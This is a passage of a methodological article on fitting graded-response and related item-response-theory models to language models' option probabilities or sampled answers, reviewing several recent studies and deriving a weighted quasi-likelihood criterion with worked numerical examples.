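# Token Probabilities or Sampled Answers as Data for Graded-Response Models of Language Models

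## What is a graded-response model, and what can a language model supply to it?

A graded-response model (GRM) is a statistical model for answers that fall into ordered categories, such as the five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of models in which the chance of each response depends on the respondent's position on some trait and on properties of the question, or item. The psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced the model in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (1969). She described it in terms of ability tests but noted that the same mathematics applies to measuring attitudes.

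Some researchers now fit the graded-response model (GRM) to data from language models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, for example, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine language models a personality inventory and fitted a GRM to the ratings. A language model can supply either answers, one per reply, or the probabilities it assigns to all the answer options before it writes anything.

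### One item, worked through

*Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) analysed an immigration survey. One item states that all undocumented immigrants living in the United States should have to return to their home country. It offers five options, numbered here from 1 to 5: strongly disagree, disagree, neither, agree, strongly agree.

The GRM describes the answer Y with one quantity for the respondent and two kinds for the item. The trait, θ, is the respondent's position on the dimension behind the items, here something like restrictiveness on immigration (with right-or-wrong items the usual word is ability). The discrimination, a, expresses how sharply the expected answer to the item changes as the trait changes. A threshold, b_k, is the trait level at which a respondent is as likely as not to answer in category k or higher. Five options need four thresholds,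 b₂ to b₅, in increasing order; option 1 needs none, because every answer is 1 or higher. The formula is

P(Y ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

and the probability of one particular option follows by subtraction: P(Y = k) = P(Y ≥ k) − P(Y ≥ k + 1), where P(Y ≥ 1) is 1 and P(Y ≥ 6) is 0.

Suppose the item has a = 1.5 and thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1.5, and the respondent sits at θ = 0.5.

| Option k | Threshold b_k | a(θ − b_k) | P(Y ≥ k) | P(Y = k) |
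|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | 1 | .023 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 3.75 | .977 | .072 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 2.25 | .905 | .225 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.75 | .679 | .497 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −1.50 | .182 | .182 |

The expected score, the average of the option numbers weighted by their probabilities, is 3.74. For a respondent at θ = −1, the probabilities are .18, .32, .32, .16 and .02, and the expected score is 2.52.

If the respondent stays at 0.5 and the discrimination doubles to 3, the probabilities become .001, .010, .171, .770 and .047. A higher discrimination makes the expected answer rise faster with the trait, and it also concentrates any one respondent's answers in fewer options. A single parameter controls both effects, which is mostly harmless with people but matters with language models.

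The Stata manual entry for *irt grm*, a command that fits the model, gives estimates from 945 people's answers to five four-option items about trust in charities. The first item has a fairly low discrimination of 0.91 and thresholds at −1.54, 1.30 and 3.31. The top threshold is more than three standard deviations above the average respondent, where there are hardly any respondents, and its standard error (0.32) is more than twice that of the middle one (0.14). When nobody uses a category, its threshold drops out. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which fits GRMs to ratings that language models gave to texts and images, describes a judge that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, so the fit returns two thresholds instead of four.

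The points where the most likely answer changes can differ from the thresholds. In Stata's first item, the most likely answer changes at about −1.35, 1.55 and 2.90, none of which is a threshold. Anyone who records only the most probable option observes these crossing points.

The formula also assumes that, when discrimination is positive, the chance of answering k or higher always rises with θ. Lei and Rodriguez object that this is too strict for some attitude items. For example, people at both extremes of the immigration debate might strongly agree that there are more important issues to deal with. Their remedy is a different class of model, in which agreement can fall and then rise again along the scale.

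The generalized partial credit model, a closer relative of the GRM, compares neighbouring options. Given that the answer is either k − 1 or k, the log-odds of k are a(θ − δ_k), where δ_k is a step parameter. Fixing a at 1 gives the older partial credit model, in the form given in *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019). The generalized model and the GRM tend to fit real data about equally well, according to *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020).

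### Why the scale of θ needs fixing

The formula uses only the difference between the trait and a threshold, multiplied by the discrimination. Adding 10 to every trait value and every threshold therefore changes no probability. Neither does doubling every trait value and threshold while halving every discrimination; in the worked item, a(θ − b₄) becomes 0.75 × (1 − 0), which is still 0.75. All these versions fit any data equally well, so data cannot show which one is right. In 1969, Samejima similarly described the origin and unit of the latent scale as arbitrary.

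The location and scale of θ have to be set by convention. One common choice is to give θ a normal distribution across respondents with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as Stata does and as Urban and Bauer (2020) do in *A Deep Learning Algorithm for High-Dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*. The other is to use an anchor item. *A Bias-Corrected Two-Stage Approach for Joint Modelling of Multidimensional Longitudinal HRQoL* (2026), a paper on health-related quality of life, describes setting that item's discrimination to 1 and one of its thresholds to 0, so that every other parameter is interpreted relative to that item.

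Under the standard-normal convention, the unit of θ is the standard deviation of θ in the sample. A discrimination of 1.5 among fifty variants of one chatbot is therefore a different quantity from a discrimination of 1.5 among a thousand voters, even for the same item. Differences in notation are a smaller problem. Okada and colleagues write the exponent as aθ − κ, so dividing their κ by a gives the threshold as defined here. Urban and Bauer multiply the exponent by a constant, typically 1.702, which would change a discrimination of 1.5 to 0.88 for the same item.

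### From next-token probabilities to option probabilities

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, as Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, explains in a study of simulated consumer choices. Internally the model computes a score z for each token, a logit, and an exponential formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

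p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets. To produce text, the software draws a token at random from this distribution, appends it and repeats.

Suppose a prompt presents an agree–disagree item and asks for a digit from 1 to 5. At the first position of the reply, Model A gives the five digits probabilities of .01, .04, .10, .30 and .05, which add up to .50. It gives another .30 to "I", which would begin a sentence such as "I agree with this", and .20 to "As", which would begin a refusal. To get option probabilities, the researcher keeps only the five digits and divides their probabilities by .50, which gives .02, .08, .20, .60 and .10.

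This is fairly standard practice. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) applied it to opinion polls, and *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) already treated it as the default. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) applied the softmax to the option logits alone, which gives the same numbers in one step. All three compared the probabilities with human survey results, and none fitted an IRT model.

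The details of this method vary. One option can correspond to several tokens, such as a digit with and without a space before it. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, adds the variants' probabilities together before rescaling. Lin also starts the reply with the cue "Answer:", so that an option is the natural next token. Probabilities read at the first position of the model's reply, without such a cue, are called first-token probabilities.

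Rescaling discards the total raw probability of the permitted answers, so Model A's vector would look the same whether that total was .05 or 1. Mohammadi recorded the total on 48 product-choice questions with the two labels "A" and "B" (again without IRT). For the model Gemma 4 12B the median was almost exactly 1, but on one question the total was .054, so nearly 95 per cent of the probability there lay on something other than a permitted answer. Mohammadi holds that the rescaled figure remains valid as a conditional probability, the chance of "A" given that the reply is "A" or "B". That is correct, but a trait estimate based on a twentieth of a model's output is weakly supported. Lin reports the total next to the rescaled values as a measure of how well the model complied with the format, which takes no extra work and seems the better practice.

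It also matters which tokens hold the lost mass. Opening words like "I" or "My" postpone an answer, which may or may not resemble the option probabilities (a separate literature covers mismatches between probabilities and written answers). Other tokens begin a refusal. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), which put yes/no questions to models, mentions replies that begin "As an AI model I cannot...", where the first token belongs to no option. When a person leaves an item blank, IRT software can skip that item for that person. Rescaling leaves no blank to skip, so the analysis treats a model's tendency to refuse as unrelated to its position on the trait, which is a doubtful assumption for an item about deportation.

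Many commercial services also return only the 20 or so most probable tokens, so the probability of an option missing from the list is unknown, not zero. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* substitutes an upper bound, the smaller of the leftover probability and the lowest probability on the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability among the missing options, subject to a cap, and assigns every option equal probability when none appears on the list. On a five-point item, that fallback gives an expected score of exactly 3, and the result is indistinguishable from that of a model that actually split its probability evenly.

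Temperature also changes the option probabilities. At T = 1 they stay as the model computed them. A temperature below 1 raises the large probabilities and lowers the small ones, and a temperature above 1 makes them more equal. At T = 0.5 Model A's vector becomes .001, .015, .096, .864 and .024, with an expected score of 3.89 instead of 3.68. At T = 2 it becomes .07, .14, .23, .39 and .16, with an expected score of 3.43. Option 4 remains the most probable at each temperature, and its probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. Mohammadi reads the probabilities before any temperature scaling. A researcher who does the same and then samples answers at T = 0.5 has data from two different distributions.

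### Four records of the same output

Model B's option probabilities for the same item are 0, .02, .03, .90 and .05. (The 0 is rounded to two decimals, since the softmax never yields an exact zero.) A study could record the two models' responses in any of four ways.

| Record | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability vector | .02, .08, .20, .60, .10 | 0, .02, .03, .90, .05 |
| Expected score | 3.68 | 3.98 |
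| Argmax answer | 4 | 4 |
| Sampled answers (one possible set of ten) | 4, 3, 4, 4, 5, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 |

The argmax answer is the single most probable option, which is the same for both models. Their expected scores differ, but a score of 3.68 could come from a concentrated distribution or a wide one. Lin scored every questionnaire item by both expected value and argmax, and cautions that the argmax may differ from the answer the model would give when writing freely. Sampled answers vary from run to run. If a study draws one answer from each model, both answers are 4 with probability .60 × .90 = .54, and the data are then identical to the argmax data.

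Anyone who has the vector can compute the expected score and the argmax and simulate any number of sampled answers. Without the vector, one can only estimate it, by drawing many samples and counting how often each answer appears.

The way a study obtains answers determines what data it can record. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on political survey questions, without an IRT model. Three methods read token probabilities: at the first token, at the first token with the vocabulary restricted to the options, or after a fixed opening such as "My answer is". Three others produce a single option. In two of these, software restricts the reply to a format that allows only valid options, with or without written reasoning beforehand. In the third, the model answers in free text and then classifies its own answer. In the remaining two methods,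 the model writes a percentage for each option. These percentages form a distribution, but they are generated text and may differ from the token probabilities. To make the methods comparable, Ahnert and colleagues also convert each single answer into a vector, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 elsewhere. A sampled 4 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which is convenient because it has the same form as Model A's vector, though it is much coarser.

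### Who the respondent is

In a GRM, the respondent is whatever receives a θ. In human testing, that is a person. With language models, it can be a distinct model or one model under a fixed persona or prompt, and published studies differ. Okada and colleagues wrote fifty personas with known personality profiles, had each model answer as each persona, and analysed every model separately, so each θ describes a persona as one particular model plays it. Choi and colleagues instead assigned θ to the rated texts and images, as a measure of quality, and treated four versions of the judging prompt as the items. In their analysis, the language model is the measuring instrument and has no θ of its own.

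Repeated samples from one model under one prompt are not additional respondents because, as Mohammadi points out, repeating an unchanged prompt means drawing again from the same distribution. Even a trivial change to the prompt can change that distribution. Adding four invisible characters after a question about two flights raised one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from .438 to .531, which changed its most probable answer. The exact prompt is therefore part of the definition of the respondent, and two studies that use the same model with different prompt layouts have, strictly speaking, studied two respondents.

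A person normally supplies one answer per item. Someone who gets the same question ten times in a row will remember the earlier answers, so the repeated answers are weak evidence of how variable the first one was. The GRM follows this practice, and Urban and Bauer write each response as a multinomial draw with a trial size of 1. A language model can start from a blank context each time, so it can supply ten or a thousand draws per item, or the response probabilities themselves. A probability vector has no trial size, but the fitting criterion must still give it some weight.

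The probabilities in a graded-response model can be read in two ways. If the model gives people at a certain θ a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, each of them might agree half the time when asked repeatedly, or half of them might always agree and the other half never. One answer per person fits either reading, and survey researchers rarely have to choose between them. A language model's option probabilities describe only how one respondent would answer if asked repeatedly, and they need not match the spread of answers among different respondents with the same trait level.

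Models A and B show how this can go wrong. The chance of answering 3 or higher, 4 or higher, and 5 is .90, .70 and .10 for Model A, and .98, .95 and .05 for Model B. In a GRM, a difference in trait shifts the log-odds at every threshold of an item by the same amount, a(θ_B − θ_A). Here the shifts are +1.7, +2.1 and −0.7, which no pair of trait values can produce, whatever the discrimination and thresholds. Model B concentrates its probability more than Model A does, putting .90 on answer 4 compared with Model A's .60. The GRM has no parameter for this difference, because the discrimination governs the spread and all respondents share it. A GRM fitted to the two probability vectors therefore cannot match both exactly, but one sampled answer from each model would not have revealed the conflict.

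## Which data have studies fitted ordinal models to so far?

At least three studies have fitted an ordinal IRT model to the output of language models, and all three used answers rather than option probabilities. Okada and colleagues used the GRM to measure how far models shift toward flattering answers on a personality inventory. To look for political leanings, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, first modelled refusals with a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, which is the GRM with only two categories, and then modelled the remaining answers with the generalized partial credit model. Choi and colleagues used the GRM to check whether models grade texts and images consistently.

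| | Okada and colleagues | Wachter and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a θ | One model playing one persona under one instruction (900 in all) | One run of one of six models (630 in all) | A text or image under evaluation |
| Items | 60 statements, or the same statements in 30 pairs; 7 points | 105 political statements; 4 points plus refusal | 4 wordings of a judging prompt; mostly 3, 5 or 11 points |
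| Decoding | Providers' defaults | Not stated | Temperature 0 |
| Answers per item | 1 per respondent | 1 per run, 105 per model | 1 per text or image |
| Model | GRM; ordinal Thurstonian model | 2PL, then generalized partial credit model | GRM |

### One sampled answer per item

Each prompt in the personality study described a persona, told the model either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression, and asked for a single integer from 1 to 7. If a reply was in the wrong format, the researchers sent the same prompt again, up to three more times, after which no failures remained. The data therefore contain no refusals, and neither do rescaled option probabilities. The scripts set no temperature, so the nine models (from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) ran at their providers' defaults. Those defaults may differ, so the amount of randomness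 in the answers may also vary by provider.

The 60 statements covered the Big Five traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness), with twelve statements per trait, and the models responded to them in two formats. In the first, a model rated each statement separately on a seven-point scale, and a GRM with five θs per respondent was fitted to the ratings. In the second, the model compared two statements at a time and marked, also on a seven-point scale, which one described the persona better. The statements in each pair belong to different traits and sound about equally desirable. For example, "Respect others" is paired with "Remain calm under pressure", and both have a desirability of 9.00 out of 9.

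For the pairs of statements, Okada and colleagues used an ordinal Thurstonian model, which gives each statement a utility of aθ for the respondent. The difference between the two utilities, divided by √2, replaces aθ in the graded-response formula. The seven answer options have thresholds as before.

They fitted each format once, pooling all nine models and both instructions, and separated the models only when computing effect sizes. Pooling puts all 900 questionnaires on one scale, but it assumes that a statement has the same discrimination and thresholds for every model. If one model concentrates its answers more than another, the shared discrimination falls between the values that would fit each model separately.

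The effect size is the average change in θ from the honest to the flattering instruction, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the fifty personas. With separate ratings, θ moved in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, and every change was significant at the 1 per cent level after correction for multiple tests. With pairs, only 4 of the 45 changes were significant. The estimated profiles matched the personas' assigned profiles somewhat less well in the paired format, although most correlations were still .50 or above. According to the paper, some of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

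Chance variation in the sampled answers probably has little effect on the main result. It makes the changes in θ noisier, which tends to enlarge the standard deviation in the denominator and shrink the effect, so the large effects appeared in spite of it. It is a bigger concern for the θ of a single persona. Stan, the software that fitted the models, returns a posterior distribution for each θ, but its width reflects how well twelve answers determine a trait if the GRM is right. Nobody observed the same model answering the same item twice as the same persona. The later analysis also keeps only the average of each posterior distribution, so the effect sizes don't account for even that uncertainty.

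The study does contain repeated answers from an earlier stage, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of 100 statements thirty times so that the statements could be matched in pairs. The agreement coefficient for a single round was .975 for GPT-5 and .980 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean identical ratings. One draw was therefore almost as good as thirty on that task. However, rating the desirability of "Respect others" is easier than deciding how a fairly disagreeable persona would rate it, and answers may be less stable on the harder task. Repeating the questionnaire for a few personas would have settled this with little extra work.

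### Many sampled answers per item

Wachter and colleagues made two fine-tuned versions each of ChatGPT 3.5 and a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, one tuned toward US liberal views and the other toward US conservative views. They kept the originals as baselines. Each of the six models replied in free text 105 times to each of 105 statements, such as "Everyone should get access to state-funded healthcare," for a total of 66,150 replies. Another language model, Mistral-Small, labeled each reply with one of four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". There was no neutral label. The paper doesn't give the sampling temperature.

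The original models declined to take a position far more often than their liberal and conservative versions. The original ChatGPT declined in 92.55 per cent of its replies, against 0.42 per cent for its liberal version and 1.66 per cent for its conservative one. The original Llama declined in 55.02 per cent, and its two fine-tuned versions in 3.54 and 12.56 per cent. The second stage, which used only the graded answers, placed both original models between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid ideological questions and that earlier studies overstated their bias by forcing them to choose an option.

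The finding about avoidance is the better supported of the two, although Mistral-Small had no neutral label, so a reply that set out both sides of an issue may well have counted as a refusal. The ideology score of the original ChatGPT rests on much less evidence. Because the model refused 92.55 per cent of the time, an average run contains graded answers to only about 8 of the 105 statements, the ones on which it took a side. Overall, about 88 per cent of the graded answers come from the four fine-tuned models, so the item parameters mostly describe how well each statement separates a model tuned to sound liberal from one tuned to sound conservative.

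A more basic problem is that the study has only six respondents, one for each model. It follows a rule of thumb that an IRT analysis needs at least five respondents per item, and it reaches 630 by counting each model's 105 runs as separate respondents. But repeated draws from one model are not new respondents, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) also point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*.

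The paper does not say how replies were grouped into runs. If each reply came from a separate call, shuffling a model's 105 answers to a statement among its runs would produce an equally legitimate data set. Within a model, no shared trait would then link a run's answers to different statements, so the discriminations would depend entirely on differences between the six models. Any standard error computed as if there were 630 independent respondents would be too small.

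(Anyone who wants to reuse the method should not copy the formulas. Both have a minus sign in the denominator where the logistic function has a plus, and the one for graded answers conditions on category j or higher, which would define a different, sequential model. The R package mirt, which the researchers used, fits the standard form.)

Still, these data hold more information about uncertainty within a model than those of the other two studies. With 105 replies per statement, the share of replies in each category can be estimated with a standard error of at most .05. The paper instead plots θ across the runs of each model, which shows how much a total score over many statements varies by chance. This is useful, but a model that splits evenly on half the statements could have the same spread as one that wavers slightly on all of them. The spread also includes Mistral-Small's sorting errors,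 and without the temperature, readers can't tell whether it reflects the model's own distribution or a sharpened version of it.

A study can instead treat repeated answers as repeated measurements. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular political questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. They drew four answers per statement at temperature 0.5, each in a separate call, and used the repetitions to judge whether differences between languages exceeded the variation from run to run. They did not run a latent-variable analysis, so the study is not a fourth ordinal application. Four answers also provide little information about any one statement, and a temperature of 0.5 makes the answers less variable than they would be at 1.

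### Only the most probable answer

Choi and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0 to make the output deterministic, so their data are in effect argmax answers. Takayama and Shimizu cite earlier work showing that, even at this setting, GPT-4 Turbo can return slightly different probabilities for identical queries. Choi and colleagues used seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models, to rate summaries, dialogue replies, chatbot answers and generated images on 20 criteria in total. Each judge saw every text or image with the original prompt and with three near-copies of it, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each prompt is an item with its own discrimination and thresholds.

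Some judges did not use the full scale. A judge that never goes below 3 on a five-point scale leaves the two lowest thresholds without an estimate, because any values far enough below all the texts would fit its ratings. Choi and colleagues argue that the fitted parameters are therefore not comparable between judges, because a discrimination estimated from three ratings may not hold for the two that the judge never gave. Unused categories can also distort the remaining parameters. Choi and colleagues instead compare θ, the parameter estimated for each text. Every judge rated the same texts, so each text has a θ from every judge, however much of the scale that judge used.

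This is a sensible way around the missing thresholds, but it makes differences in harshness hard to detect. A standard normal prior fixes the location and spread of θ in each fit, so if one judge is simply harsher than another on every text, the difference goes almost entirely into the thresholds, and the two sets of θ look alike. The paper compares the distribution of θ from a judge with the distribution from human raters, partly to detect harshness. That comparison can detect differences in shape, but it is poor at detecting a uniform shift.

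Two measures summarise how consistent a judge is. The first, C_V, starts from the spread of θ among texts that received the same rating and expresses how much this spread changes from one prompt to another. Choi and colleagues accept values below .10. The second, marginal reliability, is

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average posterior variance of θ)

and they accept values above .70. No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o did well on the relevance of summaries, with a C_V of .05 and a ρ of .92. On the complexity of chatbot answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a ρ of .87 but a C_V of 1.08. For images, ρ was never below .80 for any judge, while C_V ranged from .16 to 1.32. The paper takes this to mean that the judges order images reliably once the prompt is fixed but are sensitive to its exact wording.

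The values of ρ are probably too high. The GRM assumes that the four ratings of a text are independent given its quality, but a judge at temperature 0 that sees almost the same prompt four times will often return the same rating each time. The GRM counts these ratings as four separate pieces of evidence, so the high reliability is partly due to the judge repeating itself.

GPT-4o's ρ also depended on the number of rating options, rising from .57 to .95 when Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for the naturalness of dialogue replies with a five-point one. An argmax record distinguishes texts only by the option chosen, so a three-point scale leaves few ways for texts to differ.

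These data provide almost no direct evidence about uncertainty within a model, because the record is the same whether a judge gave its rating a probability of .51 or .99. They provide some indirect evidence, because a judge close to a tie between 3 and 4 is more likely to switch when a typing error slightly changes its probabilities. Disagreement among the four prompts may therefore partly reflect uncertainty the judge already had, but the record does not show whether it reflects that or a strong reaction to the wording. The paper cites several studies that use the token probabilities of ratings to gauge a judge's confidence, but its own GRM uses only the ratings.

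### Option probabilities

A search found no studies that fit an ordinal IRT model to option probabilities on attitude, value or personality items, and none that fit such a model to both probabilities and answers for the same items. Such studies may well exist, because the search consisted of one completed query on one preprint server and was not aimed at exactly this combination.

The closest study is by Takayama and Shimizu, who fitted a single 2PL model to both kinds of data. Their items are multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and each response is either the probability of the correct option or a record of whether the answer was correct. The data come from two public leaderboards, the first supplying probabilities and the second right-or-wrong records. Of the models, 6,465 appear only on the first, 57 only on the second, and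 22 on both. Those 22 allow a comparison of the two inputs on the same items, but the leaderboards used different prompts, which confounds the comparison.

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) used language models at temperature 0 to give each student answer one of five labels. It then reduced every grade to a binary observation, so the model it fitted was binary rather than ordinal, with the same discrimination for all items.

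Results from right-or-wrong items apply only partly to questionnaires. When an item is scored right or wrong, the probability of the correct option is the expected score and also determines the whole distribution of the score. Describing the distribution for an item with five ordered options takes four numbers, and two models with the same expected score can differ in all four. Anyone fitting a GRM to option probabilities therefore has to decide how to use the whole vector of probabilities, which Takayama and Shimizu did not have to do.

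## How does each kind of data enter the estimation?

Fitting a GRM means finding the traits, discriminations and thresholds that make the recorded answers most probable. If a respondent answers one item several times and chooses option k on n_k of those occasions, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = Σ_k n_k log P_k(θ)

where P_k(θ) is the GRM's probability for option k and the logarithm is natural. (The full expression has one more term, which contains no parameters and doesn't affect the fit.) Each pairing of a respondent with an item, or cell, contributes one such sum, and the log-likelihood of the whole data set is the total. With one sampled answer per item, a single n_k is 1 and the others are 0.

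Option probabilities can take the place of the counts. If q_k is the probability that the language model assigns to option k, the weighted criterion for a cell is

C(θ) = Σ_k q_k log P_k(θ)

In the earlier example, Model A's ten sampled answers were one 2, two 3s, six 4s and one 5. The two calculations below use the worked item (a = 1.5, thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1.5) and θ = 0.5.

| Option k | log P_k | n_k | n_k log P_k | q_k | q_k log P_k |
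|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.773 | 0 | 0 | .02 | −.075 |
| 2 | −2.626 | 1 | −2.626 | .08 | −.210 |
| 3 | −1.490 | 2 | −2.979 | .20 | −.298 |
| 4 | −0.700 | 6 | −4.198 | .60 | −.420 |
| 5 | −1.701 | 1 | −1.701 | .10 | −.170 |
| Total | | 10 | −11.504 | 1 | −1.173 |

The log-likelihood per answer is −1.150, close to the criterion's −1.173. The small gap arises because Model A gives option 1 a probability of .02 and the ten draws happen not to include it. The closeness is partly luck, because an average over ten draws would typically miss −1.173 by about .22. With a thousand draws, the typical miss would be about .02.

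As the number of draws grows, the share n_k/n approaches q_k, so the log-likelihood per answer approaches C(θ) for every θ. The same holds for a whole data set if each trait is estimated as a parameter, like the thresholds, because the total log-likelihood is then a sum over cells. Sampled answers and option probabilities therefore lead to the same estimates in the limit if the criterion has a single maximum. Much IRT software instead averages over a distribution of traits, which breaks this equivalence.

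The answers also have to come from the same distribution as the probabilities. With the item parameters held fixed, the criterion peaks at θ = 0.41 for Model A's probability vector. If the researcher reads that vector at temperature 1 but samples the answers at 0.5, the answer proportions converge on a different vector, for which the peak is at 0.63. At temperature 0 every answer is a 4, and the peak moves to 0.75, halfway between the thresholds on either side of that option. Drawing more answers does not close these gaps.

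C(θ) is highest when the GRM's probabilities equal the language model's, whatever the item parameters. For Model A that upper limit is −1.139, and the best θ on the worked item reaches about −1.17. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Maximising C(θ) therefore means choosing the GRM probabilities closest to the language model's by this measure.

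### A published version for unordered options

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, used the same weighted sum for multiple-choice questions with right answers. They started from R. Darrell Bock's nominal response model, which treats the options as unordered. Each option k has its own slope a_k and intercept c_k, and a softmax turns the values a_kθ + c_k into probabilities. They read first-token probabilities from 189 language models on 31,554 questions, treated each model's trait θ as a parameter, and added a penalty of ½θ² per model, which acts as a standard normal prior.

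Fei and colleagues' results suggest that the weighted criterion needs a more flexible response model. In the plain nominal model, using probabilities instead of single chosen options lowered the accuracy of predicting held-out choices from .670 to .657, and the rank correlation between the trait estimates and a public leaderboard of human preferences from .83 to .77. Fei and colleagues then gave each language model its own sharpness (a multiplier that concentrates or flattens its probabilities), its own preferences for answer positions, and a fallback pattern for questions that are too hard for it. With those additions, the accuracy rose to .707 and the correlation to .92.

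The GRM lacked a sharpness parameter, which it needed to describe Models A and B at once. Multiplying the exponent of the graded formula by a sharpness for each respondent would absorb much, but not all, of the difference between the two models. On the multiple-choice data, however, removing sharpness alone lowered accuracy only from .707 to .704, so the improvement did not depend on that one parameter.

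### Why this is a quasi-likelihood

A likelihood is the probability of the data under the model. The counts of sampled answers have a likelihood because the ten answers are draws from a distribution over five options. The weighted criterion treats a vector of token probabilities as one answer split into fractions. The GRM cannot generate such an answer, so the criterion is not a likelihood.

Economists met the two-option version of this problem with data such as the share of a firm's employees who join its pension plan. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, proposed fitting a share y between 0 and 1 with the likelihood of a yes/no outcome:

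y log μ + (1 − y) log(1 − μ)

Here μ is the mean that the model predicts. If μ is a logistic function of a linear predictor, the derivative of the expression with respect to that predictor is y − μ. This difference averages zero whenever the predicted mean is right, whatever the distribution of y around it, which is why the method is a quasi-likelihood. Papke and Wooldridge point out that the method also works with shares of exactly 0 or 1 without an ad hoc transformation.

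In machine learning, the same expression is the cross-entropy loss. *JE-IRT* (2025) fits an IRT model to right-or-wrong questions by learning a geometric representation of models and questions. It notes that the loss applies unchanged when a probability replaces the 0 or 1 for each answer.

The economist John Mullahy extended the approach to several shares that add up to one, such as the parts of a household's financial portfolio. Buis's *FMLOGIT* provides a Stata command for unordered shares. These regressions explain the shares by observed variables, whereas a GRM has an unobserved trait and ordered thresholds. The weighted criterion for ordered options is therefore derived from this work and from Fei and colleagues, and nobody appears to have published or tested it.

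The derivation itself is short. For one cell of a GRM, the derivative of the criterion with respect to θ is

a Σ_k q_k [1 − P(Y ≥ k) − P(Y ≥ k + 1)]

and it averages zero if each q_k averages P_k(θ). The condition is stricter than in the two-option case, because all five option probabilities must be right on average, not just a single mean.

A language model under a fixed prompt may return the same vector every time, so "on average" has to mean an average over different respondents with the same trait, whose vectors scatter around the GRM's curve. Models A and B must both deviate from the curve, but the mean can still be correct. If the deviations have a pattern (for example, if most respondents are as concentrated as Model B), the mean is wrong, and the fit returns the GRM closest to the data instead of a true one.

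### Standard errors

Software that treats the criterion as a likelihood will usually report the wrong standard errors. It computes them from the curvature of the criterion at its peak, which assumes that the data vary as much as single random answers would. A yes/no answer with a mean of .70 has a standard deviation of .46. Takayama and Shimizu cite evidence that a token probability varies across repeated runs with a standard deviation below .05 in nearly all cases. If that noise were the only source of variation, the conventional standard error would be about nine times too large. But respondents with the same trait level also differ on particular items, so the true factor is smaller and can't be known in advance.

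The sandwich estimator measures the variation in the data. In its basic form it is

H⁻¹ (Σ_c s_c s_cᵀ) H⁻¹

where H is the curvature and s_c is the derivative of the criterion for one cluster c of related responses. If the responses scatter less than single answers would, the middle term shrinks and the standard errors shrink with it.

Takayama and Shimizu cluster responses by respondent when they compute standard errors for items, and by item when they compute them for traits. This allows for dependence within a cluster but assumes that different clusters are independent. Several versions of one model family are hardly independent respondents. Questionnaires are also short. The personality study by Okada and colleagues has twelve statements per trait, so a trait's standard error would be computed from twelve clusters, which is few for a method that relies on having many.

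### Takayama and Shimizu's method, step by step

Takayama and Shimizu apply the fractional quasi-likelihood to right-or-wrong items so that models with token probabilities and models with only scored answers can share one scale. The expected response of respondent i to item j follows a 2PL model:

μ_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.702 a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

The data for a cell can be K correct answers in some number of trials, one or more reported probabilities Q of the correct option, or both. The central assumption is that, given the trait and the item parameters, each trial is correct with probability μ and each reported probability has mean μ. Takayama and Shimizu call this assumption substantive, because a token probability under one prompt need not equal the chance that a model reaches the right answer by reasoning under another.

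The assumption of a common mean can fail when answers are decoded at temperature 0. If a model gives the correct option a probability of .40 and each of three others .20, it answers correctly every time, so K averages 1 per trial while Q is .40. One of the two leaderboards in their application used temperature 0, and they accept that the common mean may not hold there.

Given the assumption, the data for each cell reduce to a total Y, the correct answers plus the reported probabilities, and a weight W, the number of observations. A model with three correct answers in five trials and one reported probability of .70 has Y = 3.7 and W = 6. The fit minimises

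L = Σ_ij [W_ij log(1 + exp(η_ij)) − Y_ij η_ij], with η_ij = c_jθ_i + β_j

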